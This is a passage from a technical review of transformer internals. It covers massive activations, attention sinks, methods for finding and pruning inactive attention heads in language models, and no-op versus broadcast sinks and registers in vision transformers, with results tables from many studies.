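| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Rescale each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but rescale the attention input only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace rescaling with Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Compute the training loss only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
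| Add a gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

Rescaling a block's output prevents it from writing an enormous value into the residual stream. Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry separately, so a large entry cannot shrink the others and a spike loses its usual effect. These changes greatly reduced the spikes but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with a long preceding text left few sinks but made the spikes ten times as large. Perplexity was 10.1 or lower in every case in the table.

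The evidence that sinks can exist without spikes is stronger than the evidence that spikes can exist without sinks. The experimenters measured the sink rate on texts of 64 tokens, but the model with the long-context loss never learned to predict anything at such early positions. Its low sink rate on those short texts may not reflect its behavior on the long texts it was trained for.

The size of a spike is also a poor indicator of how well a model works. Turning off weight decay, which normally keeps parameters small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, to 10.4. Training the standard model on twice as much text lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5.

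If spikes supply a constant, a model that has another source for it should need them less. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value. The spikes disappeared, and the model predicted text as well as the standard version. Neither fixing the extra key and value at zero nor adding a learned vector directly to the head's output removed the spikes.

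Owen and colleagues reproduced the disappearance in GPT-2, but their model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, throughout training. In a LLaMA model with a billion parameters, the same change did not remove the spikes.

| Change to LLaMA-1B | Largest activation | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 50.3% |
| Learned key and value | 1,512 | 49.6% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 49.9% |
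| Keep the variance of the weights near a target | 235 | 52.5% |
| Learned key and value, and variance target | 158 | 52.0% |

The last model had no massive activations by the 2024 definition and was more accurate than the standard model. The gain probably comes from controlling the variance of the weights, since a model with only that change did slightly better still.

### Dependence after training and need during training

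As with attention sinks, a finished model can depend on spikes that a newly trained one does not need. Zeroing a few of them destroys Llama 2 7B, while similar models work well with hardly any. The later layers of Llama 2 7B developed with a nearly constant vector at the first token, and nothing in the model adjusts when an experimenter removes it. Retraining lets every layer develop differently. A successful redesign therefore does not mean that the spikes can be safely removed from an existing model.

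Training may still need something that does the same job as very large activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this job is rescaling, in which a large value lets the model control the size of everything else. They trained models with 2 billion parameters and cut off any activation above a fixed limit. With standard attention, training failed at limits of 10 and 100. It succeeded at 1,000, but the final loss was slightly worse, at 1.970 instead of 1.964. With gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. This is good evidence that models need a way to control the size of attention outputs but can do it without very large activations.

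Two released models are consistent with this account. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no prominent massive activations in Qwen3-Next, which has gates, or in gpt-oss, which has a learned constant in its softmax. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5. Both models still have channels with unusually large values at nearly every token, a different pattern that the paper also attributes to rescaling.

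Their result for Dynamic Tanh seems to conflict with that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Without gates, Dynamic Tanh raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of the difference. The model with Dynamic Tanh trained successfully only at a rate of 0.0005, compared with 0.0043 for the standard model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their Dynamic Tanh model at their standard rate of 0.0003, and the change did no harm. Ordinary rescaling, with the spikes that accompany it, may therefore matter mainly for stability at high learning rates.

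*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) concludes that the spikes are functional. Vemula split the residual stream of small models into a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, which alone determines the final output. Spikes still formed in the protected stream, concentrated on the first token. They should not have formed there if they arose only because one stream has to serve both purposes.

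This shows that training readily produces outliers, but it does not show that models need them. Another model in the same experiment, which rescaled its queries and keys, had weak outliers with no concentration on the first token, yet predicted text about as well. The outliers in Vemula's standard model with 290 million parameters were also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so they do not closely match the massive activations in Llama.

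Training may produce spikes for a reason that has little to do with how the finished model uses them. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that attention weights also carry training signals backward. The gradient that reaches the value of token s is

∂L/∂v_s = Σ_t A_ts g_t

where g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If a thousand tokens each give the first token 0.9 of their attention, its value receives the sum of a thousand gradients, each multiplied by 0.9. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. On the way back through the rescaling step, the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the token's vector, so a spike protects earlier layers from this concentrated signal.

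Chen and colleagues tested the idea by weakening the gradients that pass through short value vectors, which sink tokens usually have. In one version, they changed only these gradients and left the values alone. The resulting 300-million-parameter model kept most of its sinks but had much smaller spikes. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a related effect in Pythia-410M, where attention gates reduced both the concentrated gradient and the massive activations.

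Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that spikes also help the model resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input vectors. They find that this resistance increases during training at about the same time as the spikes grow. This finding is a correlation, whereas Chen and colleagues changed only the gradients and saw the spikes shrink. Their experiment suggests that spikes can first grow because they keep training stable, and that attention heads then come to rely on the constant vector the spikes create.

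## How many attention heads are inactive

An attention head can have an attention sink and still contribute to the model's accuracy. By the usual measure, 94% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B have a sink on the first token of short texts. But on each of three standard tests, experimenters could remove less than a fifth of the model's heads before accuracy fell by more than 1%.

An attention head is *inactive* on a given input if setting its output to zero causes almost no loss on a stated measure. *Pruning* permanently removes a head for every input, so a head that is inactive on some texts is not always safe to prune.

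### Removing heads one at a time or together

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed each of the 96 encoder heads, one at a time, from a model that translates English into French. Only eight of these removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of the eight improved it.

The encoder could not necessarily lose the other 88 heads at once. When Michel and colleagues removed heads together from all parts of the model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, the translations got noticeably worse after about 20% were gone. A BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another could lose about 40%. Beyond these points the scores dropped sharply. Two heads may supply the same information, in which case the model can lose either one but not both. Many small losses can also add up to a large one.

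Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads. They pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model, and its BLEU score fell by only 0.15. However, they continued to train the encoder during pruning, with a penalty for each active head, so the remaining heads could take over the functions of those removed. Their result shows how few heads such a model needs if it can adapt. Michel and colleagues did no further training, so their lower figures for removable heads are a better guide to how many heads a finished model uses.

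The last heads removed in Voita and colleagues' experiments mostly had a recognizable function, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. Heads that concentrated their attention on one token also tended to be important, but this measure excluded the end-of-sentence token. Sharp attention to a real word was therefore a fairly good sign of importance, but this finding does not extend to sharp attention to a sink.

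*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) found that zeroing a few heads with an extreme estimated influence on the output improved accuracy in a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy collapsed abruptly when more than about 200 of these heads were zeroed together in one task and 400 in another, whereas zeroing random heads caused a gradual decline. The paper suggests that the model has several routes to a correct answer and fails when it loses the last one.

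### A head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head *active* at a token if it adds a significant amount to the residual stream there, and *dormant* if it adds very little. The paper's main example is the Llama 2 7B head described earlier, which has a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code.

When Guo and colleagues set this head's output to zero, the model became much worse at predicting code, but its predictions on Wikipedia hardly changed. Anyone who tested the head only on Wikipedia would conclude that it was safe to prune, but pruning it would damage the model's ability to write programs. Many other heads behaved similarly, though the conditions that activate them were often harder to describe.

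Guo and colleagues treat a sink with a small value vector as the sign of a dormant head. Their removal experiment covered only single heads, so it did not show how many heads are dormant at once or whether attention to the first token reliably identifies them.

### Twelve ways to look for inactive heads

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied both questions in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored every head on six quantities, two from each stage of the attention computation.

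| Stage | Quantity | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Average attention to the first token | High |
| | Average spread of attention (entropy) | Low |
| Value vectors | Length of the first token's value | Small |
| | Average length of all values | Small |
| Head output | Length of the output at the last token | Small |
| | Average length of the output at all tokens | Small |

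Each score also has a second version, divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in all. The division helps because typical lengths differ between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, a value vector of length 1 may be among the longest in the first layer and among the shortest in the last.

For each input, the experimenters computed one of the scores for every head, zeroed the outputs of all heads past a threshold, and recorded the model's answer. They tried seven thresholds per score, zeroing up to about 30% of heads, and also zeroed random heads for comparison. The main test was MMLU, with five solved examples before each question.

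The table gives the largest percentage of heads that could be zeroed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The labels SFT, DPO and Instruct mark versions of a model after further training.

| Model | First-token attention | Best other score | Best score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34 | 8.05 | First-token attention |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.87 | 13.04 | Average output, relative to layer |
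| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 | Average output, relative to layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.70 | 18.95 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14 | 20.60 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 | Average output, relative to layer |
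| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.43 | 14.42 | Last-token output, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55 | 7.49 | First-token attention |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.67 | 8.78 | Average output |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 | Average output, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13 | 5.76 | Average value, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 | First-token attention |
| Average | 4.61 | 12.18 | |

The comparison between 12.18% and 4.61% somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the other scores, because the 4.61% comes from one fixed rule, while the 12.18% uses whichever of the 11 other scores did best on each model. But one of those scores used alone still does much better than first-token attention. On three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report results for a head's average output relative to its layer, 8.60% of heads were removable by that score, compared with 2.64% by first-token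 attention.

The method selects different heads for each question, so the 12.18% is not a fixed set that an engineer could delete. The method also saves no computation, because the model has to compute a head's output before anyone can see that it is small.

### Why output length is a better guide than the attention map

A head's output can be small because the head attends to a first token with a small value vector, attends to a sink elsewhere, or spreads its attention over many tokens with small value vectors. Measuring the norm of the head's output detects all three cases, while measuring attention to the first token detects only the first. For example, OLMo-2 models often divide their attention between two sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as its sink.

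A head with a strong sink can still produce a sizable output, so first-token attention can also flag active heads as inactive. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to flag about 10% of heads. First-token attention flagged at most 19% of the heads that any other score flagged, except for the score that measures first-token attention relative to the layer.

First-token attention also depends on the length of the text, since a longer text offers more tokens to attend to. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the experimenters had to set the threshold for average first-token attention at 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but at only 0.077 on the much longer MMLU prompts. Attention of about 8% to the first token is too little to call a head a sink. The flagged heads were in early layers on PIQA and in late layers on MMLU. The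 thresholds for a head's average output relative to its layer were nearly the same on the two tests, at 0.435 and 0.457.

Those thresholds also show that many of the heads called inactive still had substantial outputs. A threshold of 0.457 flags any head whose output vector is less than 45.7% as long as its layer's average. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct can lose almost a fifth of its heads on MMLU, so some of these heads must add a substantial vector that the benchmark does not require.

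Further training of OLMo-2 also suggests that output length is not the whole explanation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that this training barely changes the distribution of any of their scores. Yet the share of removable heads in OLMo-2-7B rose from 8.34% to 18.95% after the first stage, meaning that MMLU accuracy became less sensitive to losing heads.

### Pruning heads by their attention to the first token

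Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, are more favorable to the attention map. They measured each head's attention to the start token on MMLU questions and permanently removed the highest-scoring heads without retraining, leaving the first and last layers intact.

In three models, removing a single head with very high start-token attention hardly affected MMLU accuracy. Removing a head with low start-token attention had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. This pattern was clearest in the deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, some heads with high start-token attention did affect accuracy.

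The next table shows how Llama-3.1-8B performed after Sok and colleagues removed many of its heads at once. Accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | No pruning | 12.5% pruned | 25% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, eight multiple-choice tests | 0.673 | 0.669 | 0.631 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.653 | 0.634 | 0.524 |
| PIQA accuracy | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 7.71 | 11.25 | 20.55 |

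Pruning a quarter of the heads barely lowered the model's score on PIQA. On MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25, the same pruning erased about a third of the model's lead over guessing. The rise in perplexity was worse still, equivalent to the probability of the correct next token falling by a factor of 2.7 on (geometric) average.

Multiple-choice accuracy can survive such a loss because the model only has to rank the right answer above a few others. If pruning makes all the options less probable by the same factor, perplexity rises but the ranking stays the same.

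Different measures can even lead to opposite conclusions about which heads to remove. Sok and colleagues compared their method with Wanda-SP, which selects heads by the sizes of their weights and inputs. At 25% pruning, Wanda-SP had a much better perplexity (10.75) but a lower mean accuracy (0.572) than their method. They conclude that perplexity on a single collection of text is a limited guide to useful abilities.

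Multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity can both miss the damage done by removing heads. When one study removed 12.5% of the heads from Qwen3-4B, mean accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.649 to 0.643, and perplexity rose only from 17.31 to 19.87. But accuracy on GSM8K, where the model has to write out solutions to mathematics problems, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. A written solution has many steps, and one error can spoil all the later ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test written answers, and cite this risk as a reason such tests are harder to analyze.

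Heads that seem redundant by one measure can also support an ability that nobody tested. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned heads that were redundant for predicting text in three models. The models predicted text as well as before, and in several cases better, but they reproduced 44% to 94% fewer of the passages they had memorized. This reduction is useful where copyright or private data is a concern, but it shows that the pruned heads had a function.

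### Useless heads and harmful heads

If removing a head does not lower the model's score on a task, the head may have no effect on the task, or it may have been making the model worse. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) separates these cases by giving each head an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The method fits the gates to a task twice, once with mild pressure to close them and once with mild pressure to open them.

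*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) summarizes a method that classifies attention heads by how their gates respond to pressure to open or close. A head is *facilitating*, meaning the task depends on it, if its gate stays open under pressure to close. It is *interfering* if its gate closes under pressure to open, and *irrelevant* if its gate follows the pressure either way.

The experimenters checked the labels by switching heads off in order of their scores. Performance fell without the facilitating heads, stayed about the same without the irrelevant ones, and improved without the interfering ones. A count of the heads a model can lose therefore includes both irrelevant heads, which do nothing for the task, and interfering heads, which harm it. The gain from removing interfering heads can also hide the damage from losing a few useful ones. Half of the eight significant heads in Michel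 and colleagues' encoder were harmful in this way.

### Sink heads that affect the output

Some heads with strong sinks matter to a model's performance. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing some sink heads clearly improved performance, but removing others with similarly high attention to the sink made it worse. The paper suggests that the values of the sink tokens carry useful information in these models.

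In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found sink heads among the most causally important heads during training. They studied small Pythia language models, which have saved copies from many stages of training. For a task such as repeating a sequence of numbers, they found the first copy that could do it and the copy just before that one. They then inserted the later copy's attention map into one head of the earlier copy and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

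Many of the heads with the largest effects were sinks or becoming sinks, especially early in training. Baherwani and colleagues excluded these heads from their main analysis to focus on patterns that were easier to interpret. The main results therefore don't show that moving attention to the first token can help a model as much as a more meaningful pattern.

This is compatible with the finding that models can lose many sink heads. Baherwani and colleagues replaced the attention map, whereas the pruning studies removed the head's output. A sink may help a half-trained head simply by keeping its output small. If so, setting the output to zero might help as much, but the experiment did not test this.

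A head's importance also changes during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tested how well Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. In the smallest model, removing one head harmed this ability early in training, and removing a different head in the same layer harmed it later. Michel and colleagues pruned a small translation model after each pass through its training data. In the first two passes, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the BLEU score.

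Fu and colleagues saw a similar trend in larger language models, where differences between heads grew early in training and then leveled off. But for models with standard attention, they define a head's importance as 1 minus its attention to the sink, so their measure has the same weakness as first-token attention.

A head that contributes nothing now could still become useful with retraining. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) reset heads that attended only to the first token and retrained them for a few minutes, after which they attended to other tokens again. The paper concludes that such heads are dormant rather than redundant. It accepts that removing them barely affects performance, so it differs from the pruning studies only on what the heads could do after retraining.

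### What a count has to specify

The share of removable heads can range from almost none to nearly a third, even for one model. The table shows the percentage of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, PIQA and WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

| Test | First-token attention | Best other score |
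|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| WinoGrande | 12.44 | 11.89 |
| PIQA | 31.30 | 25.39 |

On PIQA, first-token attention is better for identifying removable heads in this model, though the result is at the upper limit of what was tested. Averaged over all 14 models, 21.38% of heads were removable on PIQA and 14.45% on WinoGrande using the best other score, compared with 10.01% and 6.90% using first-token attention.

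Anyone reporting how many heads are inactive therefore has to state the model, the input, the performance measure and how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Pruning 12.5% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its MMLU accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, which is within a two-point limit but not a one-point limit. They must also state whether the heads were removed one at a time or together, since the two methods can give very different results, as Michel and colleagues found.

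The effect of disabling heads can also depend on how they are chosen and what replaces them. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced the attention maps of heads in Qwen3-4B with fixed average patterns instead of zeroing the heads. One method selected heads whose attention varied little, and the other selected heads whose maps were already close to the fixed pattern. With the first method, accuracy on a test of film reviews never fell by more than 3.21 percentage points. With the second, it fell by about 25.6 points when a fifth of the heads had fixed patterns, although the replacement typically changed each head less than it did with the first method.

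Counts of inactive heads are easy to misquote without these details. Fu and colleagues say that models keep their accuracy with over 25% of their heads zeroed, citing Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and Sok and colleagues. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found shares that high only for a few models on PIQA, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.9 points on MMLU when Sok and colleagues pruned 25% of its heads. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that Llama-3.1-8B stays within 1% of its original accuracy on MMLU questions with five examples when about 17% of its heads are zeroed together. Those heads are chosen separately for each question by the length of their output relative to the layer.

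## Vision transformers: one attention pattern, two computations

When many tokens attend to the same token, called an attention sink, the attention map shows a bright vertical stripe. In language models, the sink usually has a small value vector, so the heads that produce the stripe add very little. In vision transformers, the same stripe can come from two kinds of sink. Some have value vectors near zero, while others have value vectors of ordinary size and add much the same vector to every token.

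A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and turns each into a token. Many of these models also have a classification token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, so no token has the special position that the first token has in a language model.

### High-norm patches and registers

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. The patches at these spots often showed uniform background, and their final vectors were about ten times as long as those of other patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patches had vectors with a norm (length) above 150, while most were below 100. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

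Darcet and colleagues tested what these patches contained by training simple linear models to make predictions from a single token's vector. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Prediction from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car in the image | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
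| Main object in the image (ImageNet) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The high-norm patches had lost much of the information about their own location but contained a good deal of information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model learns to recognize patches that nearly duplicate their neighbors, discards their content, and uses their tokens to store and retrieve such global information.

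They therefore gave new models *registers*, extra learned tokens that are not part of the image and that the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the registers had the long vectors instead. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. DINOv2 improved much more when used with LOST, an algorithm that uses a model's internal vectors to locate objects without labels. LOST's success rate on one set of photographs rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. With OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the rate fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. Some recent designs, such as *ViT-5* (2026), include four registers by default.

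*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but also found high-norm patches in some small models. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some patches received heavy attention although their norms were not unusually high, so a bright spot on an attention map is not always a high-norm patch.

A long token vector can still have a value vector of ordinary length. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues noticed that the high-norm patches stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values. The value matrix seemed to filter them out, as one would expect if attending to these patches makes a head do nothing.

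### Moving the effect to an untrained token

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the high-norm patches in an OpenCLIP model to a few units in its feed-forward blocks. In layer 6, where the high norms first appear, fewer than ten units were consistently very active at these patches.

Jiang and colleagues used these *register neurons* to move the effect to a token of their choice. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation to that token and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The token then acquired the long vector and drew the attention. Making the same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers copied in the register neurons' high activations.

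They then added an untrained token that started as a vector of zeros and moved the effect to it. This token did almost everything that trained registers do. With DINOv2, LOST's success rate rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested high-norm tokens against an attack on the image model CLIP, which can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. They moved the high-norm vectors onto the patches that contained the writing, and the attack's success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing lowered the rate to 7.6%, so turning these patches into high-norm tokens removed their influence about as well as erasing the writing did.

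The effect can be moved to an added token, but removing it lowers accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head one fixed extra key and value, which were the averages for the added token over 1,000 images. For this task, the model needs the high-norm tokens' contribution, but that contribution can be the same for every image.

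### Diagnosing a no-op or a broadcast

Fesser and colleagues call the computation behind the stripe a no-op if the sink's value is near zero and a *broadcast* if that value is ordinary in size.

The bound on a no-op sink's value, which the worked example used earlier, follows from splitting the head's output for token i into two parts:

o_i = A_is v_s + Σ_{j≠s} A_ij v_j

Here s is the sink, which receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, δ is the greatest length of the output, and V_max is the greatest length of any value. The second part is no longer than εV_max, so the first can be no longer than δ + εV_max, which gives

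‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and V_max = 1, the bound is 0.06 / 0.95, or about 0.063. If the output were exactly zero, the bound would still be 0.053, because a small sink value could cancel the contributions of the other tokens.

The same inequality shows why a broadcast sink cannot leave the residual stream nearly unchanged. If ε = 0.05, the sink's value vector has length 1, and no other value vector in the head is longer, then each token's output has length at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

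A broadcast also leaves a trace in the outputs as a group. If the outputs for all tokens form the rows of a matrix, each row is close to a multiple of v_s, so the matrix is close to *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Fesser and colleagues measure this with the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

The singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on give the strength of the independent directions in the matrix, largest first. The stable rank is 1 if there is only one direction and 2 if there are two equally strong ones.

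To classify a sink, Fesser and colleagues compare the length of its value vector with that of ordinary value vectors and compute the stable rank of the head's output. A very small value vector suggests a no-op, and one of ordinary size with a stable rank near 1 suggests a broadcast. The stable rank alone would not be enough, since it does not measure the size of the output.

If a head adds the same vector to every token, its output is rank-one, but the differences between the tokens stay the same. Broadcasting therefore differs from over-mixing, which makes tokens more alike and which attention sinks may help prevent in language models.

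### Testing the diagnosis on two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues trained small transformers on one task that calls for a no-op and one that calls for a broadcast. For the interventions, they used a variant of the no-op task described earlier. The attention head had to add nothing to some tokens, so that they left the attention block unchanged, and cancel the rest, so that they came out as zero. It could use a fixed extra token at the start as a sink.

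In the trained head, tokens that needed no change gave the sink 99.29% of their attention, while the others gave it 1.22%. The sink's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary value vectors.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model received 32 random vectors. It had to find the one that pointed furthest in a certain direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The sink therefore had to change with each input, and its value had to carry specific information. In the second layer, an average of 96.68% of each token's attention went to the correct source.

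The table gives the mean squared error on each task after an edit to the sink. For the broadcast task, the edits are in the second layer.

| Edit | No-op task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Block attention to the sink | 0.144 | 2.269 |

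Replacing a sink's value changes the head's output by the attention weight times the difference between the new value and the old one. In the no-op task, setting the value to zero changes the output by about 0.99 × 0.063, or 0.06. Inserting an ordinary value at the same place changes it by nearly 8, so the attention to the sink can transmit a large vector. Zeroing has little effect because the sink's original value is already close to zero.

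Blocking the sink shifts its attention to the other tokens, as in the earlier worked example. Their combined share rises from 0.71% to 100%, so their contributions grow by a factor of about 140. A no-op sink therefore still works when its value is removed, but not when attention to it is blocked.

In the no-op task, swapping in the sink's value from another input changes nothing, because the sink is a fixed token with the same value for every input. In the broadcast task, this swap is the most informative edit. The error against the original target rose to 1.949, while the error against the other input's target fell from 1.914 to 0.230, so the model had broadcast the other input's vector. Inserting an ordinary value from that input changed the output by about as much but did not move it toward either target.

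Zeroing can be misleading, as the first layer of the broadcast model shows. That layer also gave the correct source over 90% of its attention, and zeroing the source's value there raised the error to 4.365, more than in the second layer. But replacing the value with one from another input barely moved the output toward that input's target. The first layer's sink was necessary, but the sink's value did not carry the information that the model finally broadcast.

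### Both computations in one pretrained model

Fesser and colleagues found that in pretrained DINOv2 and OpenCLIP models, the classification token was the main sink in early layers and patches were the main sinks in deeper layers. Sinks were also concentrated in certain heads. In one DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one.

The sinks in the largest DINOv2 model fell into two groups. In early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth as long as the baseline for ordinary values, as expected of no-ops. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs that were nearly rank one, as expected of broadcasts. A version of the model with four registers had the same two groups, but mostly on the registers, and most of the register sinks looked like no-ops.

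Fesser and colleagues then repeated the toy edits on these pretrained models and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. For no-op sinks, zeroing caused little change, but blocking and inserting an ordinary token's value were both disruptive. For broadcast sinks, both zeroing and blocking caused large changes, so their values affect the rest of the model.

Unlike the sinks in the toy model, the broadcast sinks in the heads tested seem to add a vector that is largely the same for every image, much like the bias terms that massive activations supply in language models. Replacing a sink's value with that of a sink from another image, or with the head's average sink value, changed the patches much less than inserting an ordinary value did. If the sinks had mainly passed on information about the image, a value from the wrong image should have changed the patches considerably.

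Jiang and colleagues offer a likely reason. A few very large activations outweigh the rest of a high-norm token's vector, as in language models. If those activations hardly vary between images, the token's value will hardly vary either.

### Information that a token holds and information that a model uses

Experiments on registers support this account. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all register vectors at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest DINOv2 model with registers and fell only from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest.

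*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares several replacements. The table shows results for a small version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In segmentation, a simple classifier labels each part of an image, and the score measures how much the labelled regions overlap with the correct ones.

| Content of the registers | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
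|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zero | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Average over many images | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with matching mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from another image | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The other rows show that the model needs only something that resembles a register. Zeroing alone would wrongly suggest that it needs the information the registers hold. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers received in training, and Parodi and colleagues found that it disturbed those layers' attention patterns far more than the average did.

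These results count against part of the original hypothesis about high-norm patches. A linear classifier can read information about the whole image from the tokens. In DINOv2, for example, Jiang and colleagues identified the main object with 84.5% accuracy from their added token, compared with 85.6% from the classification token. But models classify images just as well when their registers contain an average or another image's data, so they do not need to retrieve that information for this task.

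Tasks other than classification can use the information in the registers. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images from the final vectors of DINOv2 and DINOv3. Adding the registers to the patches lowered the squared error by about 3%. When they combined the original image's patches with registers from a recolored copy, the colors of the reconstruction shifted toward those of the copy. The registers therefore hold usable information about an image's overall appearance. However, a separate network was trained to use this information, so the result does not contradict the finding that the vision transformer itself can classify images without it.

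### Redesigns that move the sinks

If no-op sinks let heads do nothing, a gate on each head's output should make the sinks unnecessary, as it does in language models. Fesser and colleagues tested this in 24-layer vision transformers that they trained without labels.

They also designed a replacement for broadcast sinks. This *global pathway* adds a weighted average of all the tokens to each token, with a separate gate for each token. The average is not a token, so no head can attend to it. In the toy broadcast task, the pathway alone changed little, and the strongest sink still drew 91% of the attention. When training also penalized the part of the attention output that all tokens have in common, the strongest sink drew 6%, and the error was about the same.

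The next table gives the number of sinks per image and the scores of simple classifiers that use each model's vectors. ADE20K and VOC are segmentation tests.

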